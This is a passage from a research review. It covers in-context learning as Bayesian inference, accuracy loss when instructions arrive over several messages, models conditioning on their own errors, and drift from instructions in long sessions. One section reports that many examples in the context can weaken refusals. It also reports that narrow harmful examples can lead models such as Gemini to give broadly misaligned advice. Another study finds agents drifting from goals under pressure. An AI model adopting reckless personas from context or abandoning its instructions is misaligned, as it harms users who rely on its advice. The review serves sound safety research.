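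On the sentiment task with rotated labels, the correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, took on the personas after only a few examples, evidently because its size made it quicker to follow the context.

A good fit alone cannot establish that a model performs Bayesian inference, because other curves have a similar shape. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a related Bayesian formula with three non-Bayesian ones, using small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to all the data, the four formulas had errors of 2.7 to 2.8 per cent of the average value. When the researchers fitted each formula to only the first 5 per cent of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 4.9 per cent and the others had errors of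 6.2 to 11.4 per cent. This second test is better evidence for the Bayesian account, though the artificial data came from a process that suits it.

### Earlier work on overriding a prior

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that when the examples in a prompt reversed the meaning of labels, small models kept to the ordinary meaning, while the largest ones followed the examples. GPT-3 models fell in between, with accuracy dropping only to the level of guessing when all labels were flipped.

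Context windows then grew large enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues reported that many examples could override biases from pretraining that a few examples could not. Bigelow and colleagues took their sentiment task from that paper.

With more examples, small models can follow swapped labels more often than the 2023 results suggest. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B film reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped. One swapped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Eight lowered it from above 90 per cent to just under 50, so about half of the answers followed the swapped labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot reverse the meaning of a label. However, the tests stopped at eight examples, and on the Bayesian account a model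 that follows the new scheme half the time is at its tipping point.

Examples can also teach a model something nobody intended. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights on classification tasks in which the examples for one label were long and those for the other were short. Length had nothing to do with the right answer, but the models became less accurate on new items whose length did not match their label's examples. The bias appeared at around eight examples and usually grew with more. On one dataset, a difference of about three words between the two labels was enough to cause it.

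Schoch and Ji then put the bias into the weights by fine-tuning models on 200 examples selected in the same way. Sixteen randomly chosen examples in the context offset the bias. Examples with the opposite pattern worked less well, because the models picked up the opposite bias. In this case a short context outweighed recent fine-tuning, though commercial assistants are post-trained on far more than 200 examples.

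### What post-training can change

In the formula, training can lower b, which makes a behaviour less likely at the start, or lower γ, which makes each example count for less. Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made it harder to learn from context. This is why a large number of examples can also weaken a model's refusals.

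Training can also change how much examples count. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned on tasks with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels, so the models could learn what a symbol meant only from the examples. On a test that counted flipped labels as correct, ordinary instruction-tuned models mostly ignored the flips and scored far below chance. The symbol-tuned models scored at chance or slightly above, although their extra training had contained no flipped labels.

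If training can teach a model to rely more on examples, it can presumably also teach one to discount some of them. In the invented case, halving γ would have the same effect as doubling b and move the tipping point to 144. If γ fell to zero for a certain kind of example, the tipping point would disappear. The claim that enough context always outweighs training therefore holds only if the model continues to treat the context as evidence.

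### Inference or copying?

A simpler explanation is that the model copies patterns from earlier text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a contract has mentioned "Okafor Holdings" and "Okafor" appears again, the head makes "Holdings" more likely to come next. In the sentiment task, the model could copy more loosely by finding the earlier sentence most similar to the new one and reusing its label. A longer list would be more likely to contain a close match, so under this explanation, too, the effect should grow with the number of examples.

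Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of unrelated words, produced by random walks over hidden networks that linked each word to certain neighbours. They used two 16-word networks, a grid with 24 links and a ring with 16. The model could predict a valid next word either by copying word pairs that had already occurred or by representing the network as a whole. Arditi had argued earlier in 2026 that induction heads fully explain success on this kind of task.

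The researchers fitted a version of the Bigelow formula and found that the model needed more text to commit to the grid than to the ring. They interpret this as evidence that the model has a prior against more complicated structures and is not only copying. The inference is weak because a model that only copied would also need more text for the grid. The grid has more links, so a walk of a given length passes over each one less often.

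Their measurements inside the model are more informative. When the context mixed both walks in equal parts, the internal vectors for the 16 words contained the shapes of the grid and the ring at the same time, in separate directions. Simple copying would more likely have blended the two. The researchers also took the final token's vector from a run on the grid and inserted it into a run on the ring. In the late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including for pairs that had never occurred in the ring text. Some of that preference may still come from copying, because the run that supplied the vector had the grid walk in its context.

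Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference operate together. This is a reasonable reading for a single small model on an artificial task. The distinction matters in practice because copying should mostly affect replies that resemble earlier text, while a model that infers a general rule or character from the examples may apply it to unrelated questions.

### A weight update on paper

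Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe in-context learning as a temporary change to the weights. In each transformer layer, attention passes a vector to a small network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the vector for token x without the context and A(C, x) the vector with it. The researchers look for a change ΔW that makes the layer behave without the context as it would have behaved with it:

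(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

The smallest such change is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying this by A(x) cancels the denominator and leaves W(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is exactly the difference the context makes. In a 10-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, a run with the context matched a run with altered weights to about one part in a million.

The equivalence is exact, but the server never computes the weight change ΔW, and each token needs a different one. Suppose, with single numbers instead of vectors, that W is 4 and the context changes the attention output for one token from 2 to 3. The layer's result rises from 8 to 12, and a weight of 6 would give 12 without the context. If the context changes the attention output for another token from 5 to 5.5, the equivalent weight is 4.4. No single set of weights reproduces the context's effect exactly for every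 token, although Dherin and colleagues could approximate one for a small model.

In their regression experiments, these implicit changes reduced the model's error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in a similar direction. This helps explain how a model with fixed weights can behave as if it had been trained further. Unlike the Bayesian formula, however, the equivalence cannot be used to predict whether a model will change its behaviour after 10 examples or 1,000, because it holds for any text, including text with nothing to learn from, and even for an untrained model.

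### The form of the evidence

A Bayesian reasoner should draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, however it is presented. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future* to test whether nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights do this. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50 per cent, but further tosses should move the second estimate much less.

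The researchers showed the models either a full record of 64 tosses or a one-sentence summary giving the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The right answer is 64 in both cases. Across the models, the record was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

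If 32 of the first 64 coin tosses are heads, and then 12 of the next 16, the correct estimate of the chance of heads is 45/82, or 55 per cent. A model that treats the first 64 tosses as worth only 9 would estimate 65 per cent, and one that treats them as worth 151 would estimate 52 per cent. Both would have estimated 50 per cent before the new tosses. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the old evidence was worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Much of the error therefore seems to come from failing to tally the evidence.

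Li and colleagues also found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of heads as the next item in the sequence followed the record fairly closely. But when the three smallest models were asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, their estimates moved by at most a third of what the record warranted. A long context may therefore change how a model continues a sequence but have little effect on its answers to questions about that sequence.

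Evidence in a conversation usually arrives in pieces. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights the result of one coin toss per turn, for 100 turns. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to 50 per cent and those of the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100. The smaller models also gave visibly different estimates when they received the same tosses in a single message.

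These results don't contradict the broad claim, since consistent evidence did change the models' behaviour. But they undermine the idea that N has a fixed meaning. γ depends on the format of the evidence and on the question the model has to answer, so a tipping point measured with one format may not hold for another.

### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that narrow examples in the context can have a similar effect without any training. They explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context.

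The Bayesian account may explain why the effect spreads. Several answers that recommend reckless investments fit the hypothesis "this assistant gives bad financial advice", but they also fit "this assistant is reckless". If pretraining has made the second character more probable than the first, the examples will raise its probability more, and a reckless character would affect answers on every topic.

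Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which feature of the context is responsible. They used sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They presented the answers as examples of how an assistant responds in one condition, and as excerpts from documents to consult in the other. They then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects, and a second model judged whether each reply was misaligned.

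Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often after the examples than after the documents for finance, and 32 points more often for sports. After the documents, fewer than 1 per cent of its replies were misaligned. The gap appeared in all ten sets of answers for each subject and remained about as large after the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off existing social support when given the examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community when given the documents.

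A further experiment placed the harmful answers in the conversation history, either as earlier replies by the assistant or as results from a tool.

| History and request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or tool history, no request to continue it | 0–4.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Assistant history, with a request to continue in the same way | about 45 points higher | 35.2% (finance), 19.0% (sports) |
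| Tool history, with a request to continue in the same way | about 45 points higher | under 2% |

The content of the answers and their apparent authorship were therefore not enough to produce misaligned replies. There also had to be a sign that the model should continue in the same manner, and that sign had little effect on Grok when the text came from a tool. Harmless answers with the same request produced no misaligned replies. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used requests that had produced misaligned replies in 40 to 56 per cent of cases. A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in every condition.

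GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. These differences support the idea that training can teach a model how much to rely on a certain kind of context.

The simple formula also does not predict how the effect changes with the number of examples. In Gemini, two to eight financial examples had the strongest effect, which weakened in longer contexts as refusals became more common. With only two hypotheses, the formula cannot produce an effect that rises and then falls. It could with a third hypothesis, that the situation calls for a refusal, because a long series of harmful answers may also be evidence for that. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

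### From demonstrations to conversations

In these experiments, N is the number of examples of a behaviour, however long the context is. If a yes-or-no exchange takes 50 tokens, the 36 examples in the invented case fill only 1,800. A discussion of gardening that is 20 times longer contains no evidence about the labels of financial news, so it should not change b + γN^(1−α). The account explains an effect of content and doesn't predict that length alone will change behaviour.

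Experimental examples are also unusually uniform, since they all support the same behaviour. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues counts the examples that contradict each hypothesis, so it can be extended to a mixed series, although they tested only uniform ones. If a share f of the examples fits the new behaviour and the rest fit the old one, the evidence term shrinks to (2f − 1)γN^(1−α). In the invented case, the tipping point rises from 36 examples to 144 when three quarters of them fit the new behaviour and to 900 when 60 per cent do, and there is no tipping point when only half do.

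Most ordinary conversations are mixed in this way. In 200 messages about a business plan, few show what the assistant's verdict should be, and those few may conflict. Applying the tipping points from persona experiments here would greatly overstate each message's influence.

The most uniform material in a long chat is often the assistant's own replies. If it has opened 80 replies with a compliment, the context contains 80 consistent examples of an assistant that opens with compliments. The low rates for plain assistant history in the study by Liu and colleagues suggest that a model often will not continue such a pattern when it is harmful, but those harmful answers conflicted with some of the strongest tendencies that post-training instils. A slightly warmer tone conflicts with training very little. With b = −2 in the invented case, the tipping point is only four examples. The formula therefore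 predicts that style and tone will shift much earlier in a conversation than safety behaviour, if safety behaviour shifts at all. Errors that a model repeats from its own earlier output and personas that fade over many turns may be related effects, but they need separate tests.

Taking part in a conversation also changes how models use evidence. In another part of their study, Samanta and colleagues gave models accounts of social conflicts, either as text to observe or through a simulated chat with the person involved. The models favoured that person more after the chat, although the evidence was the same. In a medical version, models were worse at judging how urgently a patient needed care when they had taken part in the conversation. Neither effect could have been predicted by counting the facts for and against each answer.

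## Experiments on accuracy and instruction-following in long sessions

To test accuracy, researchers give a model the same task in a short context and in a longer one, and compare how often it succeeds. A sum or a database query has a correct answer, so they can score thousands of conversations automatically. They can also edit the conversation that precedes the last request to find out whether the amount of text, its content or the model's own replies affect the success rate.

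### One task spread over several messages

People often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects accuracy by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of its school mathematics problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one per message, with the melting last. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, but a model that fixes its answer before the last message will probably give three.

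The researchers split 600 instructions in this way. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and API calls, solving mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers tested 15 models with ten runs per instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. They checked several hundred by hand and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2 per cent.

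On average, models lost 39 per cent of their original score when the instruction arrived in pieces across several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 97 to 68 points out of 100 on Python functions and from 98 to 36 on API calls. The rewording explained little of the drop, because models kept 95 per cent of their original score when the user sent all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list.

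Laban and colleagues divide the fall in scores into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th from 70 to 20.

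Part of this contrast comes from the measure, because four of the six tasks score each run as either right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when given one message but in only five when given several. Its average halves, yet its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The figures are therefore weak evidence that unreliability is a separate defect, but they do show that the models could still solve most of the split tasks some of the time.

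Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to about 3 points when it received the whole instruction at once, but unreliability stayed near 30 points when the instruction arrived in pieces. Even at temperature 0, a rounding difference can change the first reply, which then becomes part of the input for every later reply.

### Early answers rather than length

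These conversations were short. According to the 2026 version of Laban and colleagues' study, a typical instruction had three to five pieces, no task needed more than 20,000 tokens, and most fitted within 8,000. Accuracy also dropped as soon as the user sent two messages instead of one. In a test with 31 unusually complex instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

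The amount of text therefore cannot be the main cause. Two further conditions repeated the user's information to test whether the models had lost track of it. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks from Laban and colleagues.

| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
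| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the fourth condition, the last message repeats every requirement, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start of a conversation. Forgetting cannot explain this remaining loss. The two cases differ in the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own failed attempts. The gap appeared even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations by crediting a model with the best of all its attempts.

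Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that attempt. In the snowball problem, three hours is a reasonable estimate until the user mentions melting, but once the model has given it, the estimate and the reasoning behind it are part of every later input. Models also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, and long replies introduced more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were on average a third longer. A system prompt warning that the user might reveal the task gradually raised scores by only about 1 per cent.

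A seventh task supports this explanation. The user sent a German document two sentences at a time and each time asked for an English translation of everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation valid, so an early answer does no harm. Tasks are harder when a new requirement changes the whole solution. Scale Labs reports that the top model scored 57.5% on the part of its multi-turn benchmark that asks for repeated edits.

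*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a rival account, attributing the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand. Adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as an explicit instruction before the assistant answers significantly reduced the loss. The two accounts are compatible, because a clearer instruction also leaves the model less to guess.

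*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back from answering in the middle of a conversation and, at the last message, to match the answers they gave when they received everything at once. It concludes that such training can largely close the gap between the two conditions. This is good evidence that the loss comes from behaviour that training can change rather than from a limit of the architecture.

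### Re-tests on newer models

Laban and his team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is a separate re-test that includes more recent models. It used the same six kinds of task but scored only the final answer. Splitting the instruction lowered scores by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The drop for GPT-5.6 Luna was almost a third smaller than for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but still considerable. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions, but not the smallest drop.

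The problem can also persist when the model has access to documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search for relevant text before they answer. Some did worse as soon as the question was presented as conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across several messages. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message accuracy.

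*ToolTurns* (November 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents an opening request and then follow-ups that depend on it. Models scored 2 to 16 points lower on the second follow-up than on the opening request. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both, falling from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent. Every model lost more at the first follow-up than at the second, so here too the loss did not grow steadily with the conversation. Grading errors may account for part of the drop, because the model that graded the answers had no access to tool results from earlier requests and may have marked correct reuse of them as unsupported.

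### Blanking the model's earlier replies

If early mistakes mislead a model, removing its earlier replies should help. Li, Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 of their conversations with the user's messages unchanged. They replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model generate a new final answer.

Blanking the replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the 19 or so points that the five models had lost on average when the instruction was split. Some scores changed much more, in both directions. Scores on API calls rose by 22 points, while scores on Python functions fell by 13, perhaps because the earlier replies contained usable code. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 15 points. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329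 successes into failures.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether the shorter history explained the improvement. In 264 conversations, they replaced the original replies with "Acknowledged", repeated to match each reply's word count. Scores rose by 6.8 points with these long replacements and by 6.9 with the short ones. The content of the replies therefore mattered, but their length made no measurable difference. However, the repeated word is unusual filler and may have effects of its own.

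They then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64 per cent of these, blanking at least one of the replies improved the result. This figure probably overstates the influence of individual replies, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results and tried about six changes in each, so some would improve by chance. When they twice repeated the tests behind 60 of the largest effects, 17 changed category (better, worse or unchanged) at least once. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether blanking it helped.

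### Planted errors in a running sum

In a real conversation, mistakes and length increase together. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two with a very simple task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "river" (−30), the correct replies are 12 and −18.

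If a model performs each step correctly with a constant probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate on each step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a small improvement per step can greatly lengthen the task a model can finish. Actual models did much worse than their accuracy on the first step suggested. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

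Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each turn, counting a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still declined as the task went on. The growing amount of text may have made the task harder, or the model's own mistakes may have made further mistakes more likely.

To separate the effect of a longer context from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, controlled the share of errors in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss must come from the longer context. This loss shrank as models grew, and models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the history was always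 the same length. This is the clearest demonstration of self-conditioning, which also affected the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that greater size did not help because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, including this one. In the Bayesian account, the planted errors are consistent examples of an assistant that adds badly. The experiment fits this explanation but does not test it against others.

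Reasoning before each answer did remove the effect. Qwen3 models trained to do this were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text, or that removing old reasoning from the history may have made each turn more independent. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

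Ordinary models still lost accuracy as the planted errors increased, even when asked to work step by step. When the researchers deleted the earlier steps from the history, these models stopped writing out steps and continued the history's pattern of bare answers. Asking models to check their previous total before each new word had mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first but used up their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

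Keeping only the most recent turns in the input, a method called a sliding window, also improved accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller window worked better because it contained fewer old errors. The method suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total and the dictionary. In the snowball problem, the same window could delete the user's opening question.

Reasoning protected models in this experiment but not in the one by Laban and colleagues. The tasks differ in what a model can know at each turn. Here, the user names a word, which is all the model needs for that step, so careful reasoning can produce the right answer whatever the history contains. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, a user might ask only how long Jay will take, without giving the details needed to answer, and extra reasoning gives the model more room for assumptions.

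### Counting, calculating and recognising

A running sum combines several skills, so a wrong total does not show which one failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored the skills separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 short records one after another. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and repeat a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

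Over 20 runs, the counter made no error in 8,000 steps. Copying and adding went wrong in fewer than 1 step in 100, with no clear change over time. The error rate for recognising duplicates, however, rose from about 0.2 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second.

The model recognised duplicates 5 or 40 steps apart as well late in the run as early on, so the rise in errors did not mean that it had become worse at the same task. But duplicates 150 or 300 steps apart could only occur late, and the model missed a quarter of those 150 steps apart. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the 3,740 steps after the midpoint, compared with once in the 3,860 steps before it. As the list of old codes grows, a new code is more likely to resemble one of them.

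Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record and removed it after the model answered. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers that repeated the experiment, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count. Performance on copying and adding hardly changed. At step 100, the input was only about 14 per cent longer with the block than without it (6,668 tokens against 5,860), so the counter could fail without a large increase in length. A list of the codes seen so far, which should have helped, reduced errors in recognising duplicates but also made the counter fail in all 20 runs.

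The model's count depended on the last value in the history. When Serval changed one of the counts to be 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. The task partly required this, since the model had to carry the count forward, but the result shows how a single slip can last for the rest of a session.

These results come from one small, compressed model, and a counter that goes up by one is easier to maintain than a running sum. Sinha and colleagues found that running sums become less accurate even without irrelevant text. Serval argues more generally that a single success rate can hide opposite changes. For example, a product that inserts notes into a conversation might help the model recall facts while making it worse at tracking a value it has to update.

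### How much is plain forgetting?

Retrieval tests measure whether a model can find something in a very long input. One of the hardest, the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce its reply to a particular one. The comparison *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) gives these scores near the million-token limit.

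| Model | Length tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million tokens | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |

All three models had context windows of about a million tokens, but they differed greatly in how well they used them. All three now have successors, so the scores are better evidence of how much models of one generation vary than of how well the best models perform at the end of 2026.

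The test is also much harder than most conversations. A million tokens would take almost 4,000 turns at 260 tokens per turn, the average in the conversation about delusions by Nicholls and colleagues. Few users ask eight nearly identical questions and later need the reply to the fifth. Forgetting can matter in very long agent runs or large collections of documents, but it is a poor explanation for an error that appears after three messages.

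### Does drift from instructions level off?

A model can also stop following instructions about tone, format or role while still solving its task correctly. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues reported in *Measuring and controlling instruction (in)stability in language model dialogs* that chatbots of the time drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. If this drift kept growing, an assistant would eventually ignore its system prompt. One possible cause of the drift is that attention is spread over more tokens as the input grows.

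Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. At each turn, they compare the test model's probabilities q for the next token with the probabilities p of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all possible tokens y:

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

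If the two models give identical probabilities, D is 0. If there are only two possible tokens, and the test model gives them 90 and 10 per cent while the reference gives them 50 per cent each, D is about 0.37.

Two experiments measured how far Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B diverged from GPT-4.1 over the course of a conversation. In one, the models had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user pushed against these rules, for instance by asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other, which used the τ-bench benchmark, the models played shop or airline customers with a fixed goal. The divergence went up and down but did not keep increasing.

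The researchers describe this with a recurrence, a formula that gives each value in terms of the one before:

next D = D + g(D) + noise − r

Here g(D) is the systematic tendency to drift, and r is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive when D is small and negative when D is large, it acts as a restoring force that returns the divergence to an equilibrium, D*. To estimate it, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

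change in D = a + bD, so D* = −a/b

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is above its equilibrium and rise when it is below. Its distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + b each turn, so half the distance remains after one turn if b is −0.5, and none remains if b is −1. If b is below −2, the distance grows and the divergence switches from one side of the equilibrium to the other each turn.

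| Model and condition | Slope b | Equilibrium D* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.957 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reminders | −1.049 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.007 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders | −1.432 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.444 | 17.6 |

All the slopes are negative, but this is weak evidence for a restoring force, because random scatter would also produce negative slopes. If the divergence scattered at random around 15 and no turn influenced the next, a lower value would usually follow a 20, and a higher value would usually follow a 10. The fitted line would then have a slope of about −1 and an equilibrium of 15, although nothing pulls the values back. Three of the six slopes in the table are within 0.05 of −1. The slope of −2.444 would mean that deviations grow from turn to turn, which contradicts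 a stable equilibrium. With so few turns, noise more likely distorted that estimate.

Using GPT-4.1 as the reference also limits the conclusion. It receives the same growing conversation as the test model, so the divergence between them could stay the same even if the conversation drew both away from their instructions in the same direction. Two models that follow an instruction equally well may also choose different words, in which case their divergence would already be high at the first turn. Most of the equilibrium value probably reflects such lasting differences between GPT-4.1 and the much smaller test models.

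Dongre and colleagues also had a judge model, OpenAI's o1, rate how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal. The ratings were stable or improved slightly over the conversation. This supports the narrower claim that these models did not steadily deteriorate within about ten turns, but it does not show what happens after 200. A decline of 1 per cent per turn would be hard to detect in ten noisy turns but would matter greatly over a few hundred.

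In the rewriting task, a user may ask for an anecdote in a text that must remain academic. A model that complies may have forgotten the rule, or it may have given priority to the more recent request. Restating the rule would help in either case, so a successful reminder cannot show which happened.

### What reminders can repair

In the customer conversations, Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered the average divergence by 6–12 per cent, depending on the model, and raised the judge's ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In some cases, the divergence later rose again. The fitted equilibria are less consistent, since the one for Llama 3.1 70B rose with reminders, so the ratings are better evidence that reminders helped.

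In Serval's counting experiment, with irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. It failed in none when a reminder giving the exact last correct count also came before each record. With neutral text of the same length instead of the reminder, it failed in 19 runs. The reminder worked because of its content, though its wording as an instruction may have contributed.

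A single reminder was much less dependable. In 15 runs, Serval gave one reminder after the first counting error. The count then stayed correct for at least five steps in eight runs, but later went wrong again in four of those. In five other runs it never became correct. Both the one correct statement and the growing series of wrong counts in the model's own replies influence its next count.

Repeating the rules had the opposite effect, which shows that even a correct and relevant reminder can do harm. When Serval restated the full rules of the task before every record, the model made a mistake in recognising duplicates within the first 25 steps of every run, and in six of eight runs on one computer the counter failed too. There were only a few such runs, but the effect was large. The exact count gave the model a value it could use immediately, whereas the rules added text to each step but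 no information about progress.

### Goals and repeated mistakes in agents

An agent may have to pursue one goal through hundreds of actions. Arike and colleagues (2025) found that agents can drift from their goal when competing objectives put them under pressure. Serval points out that the study measured drift over whole episodes. A score for a whole episode can show that an agent ended up pursuing something else, but not at which step it changed course, or whether it had lost track of the original goal or given another one priority.

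Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic agent work. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three benchmarks and counted the runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33 per cent on WebShop, which sets shopping tasks, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in a text-based world. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed.

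These percentages are probably too high as estimates of self-conditioning. An agent that misunderstands a web page may make the same mistake ten times because the page is still confusing, even if its earlier attempts don't influence it. In the running-sum experiment, accuracy recovered when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with correct ones. Nobody made that change in the agent runs, so they don't establish why the mistakes recurred.

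## Experiments on opinions, values and persona

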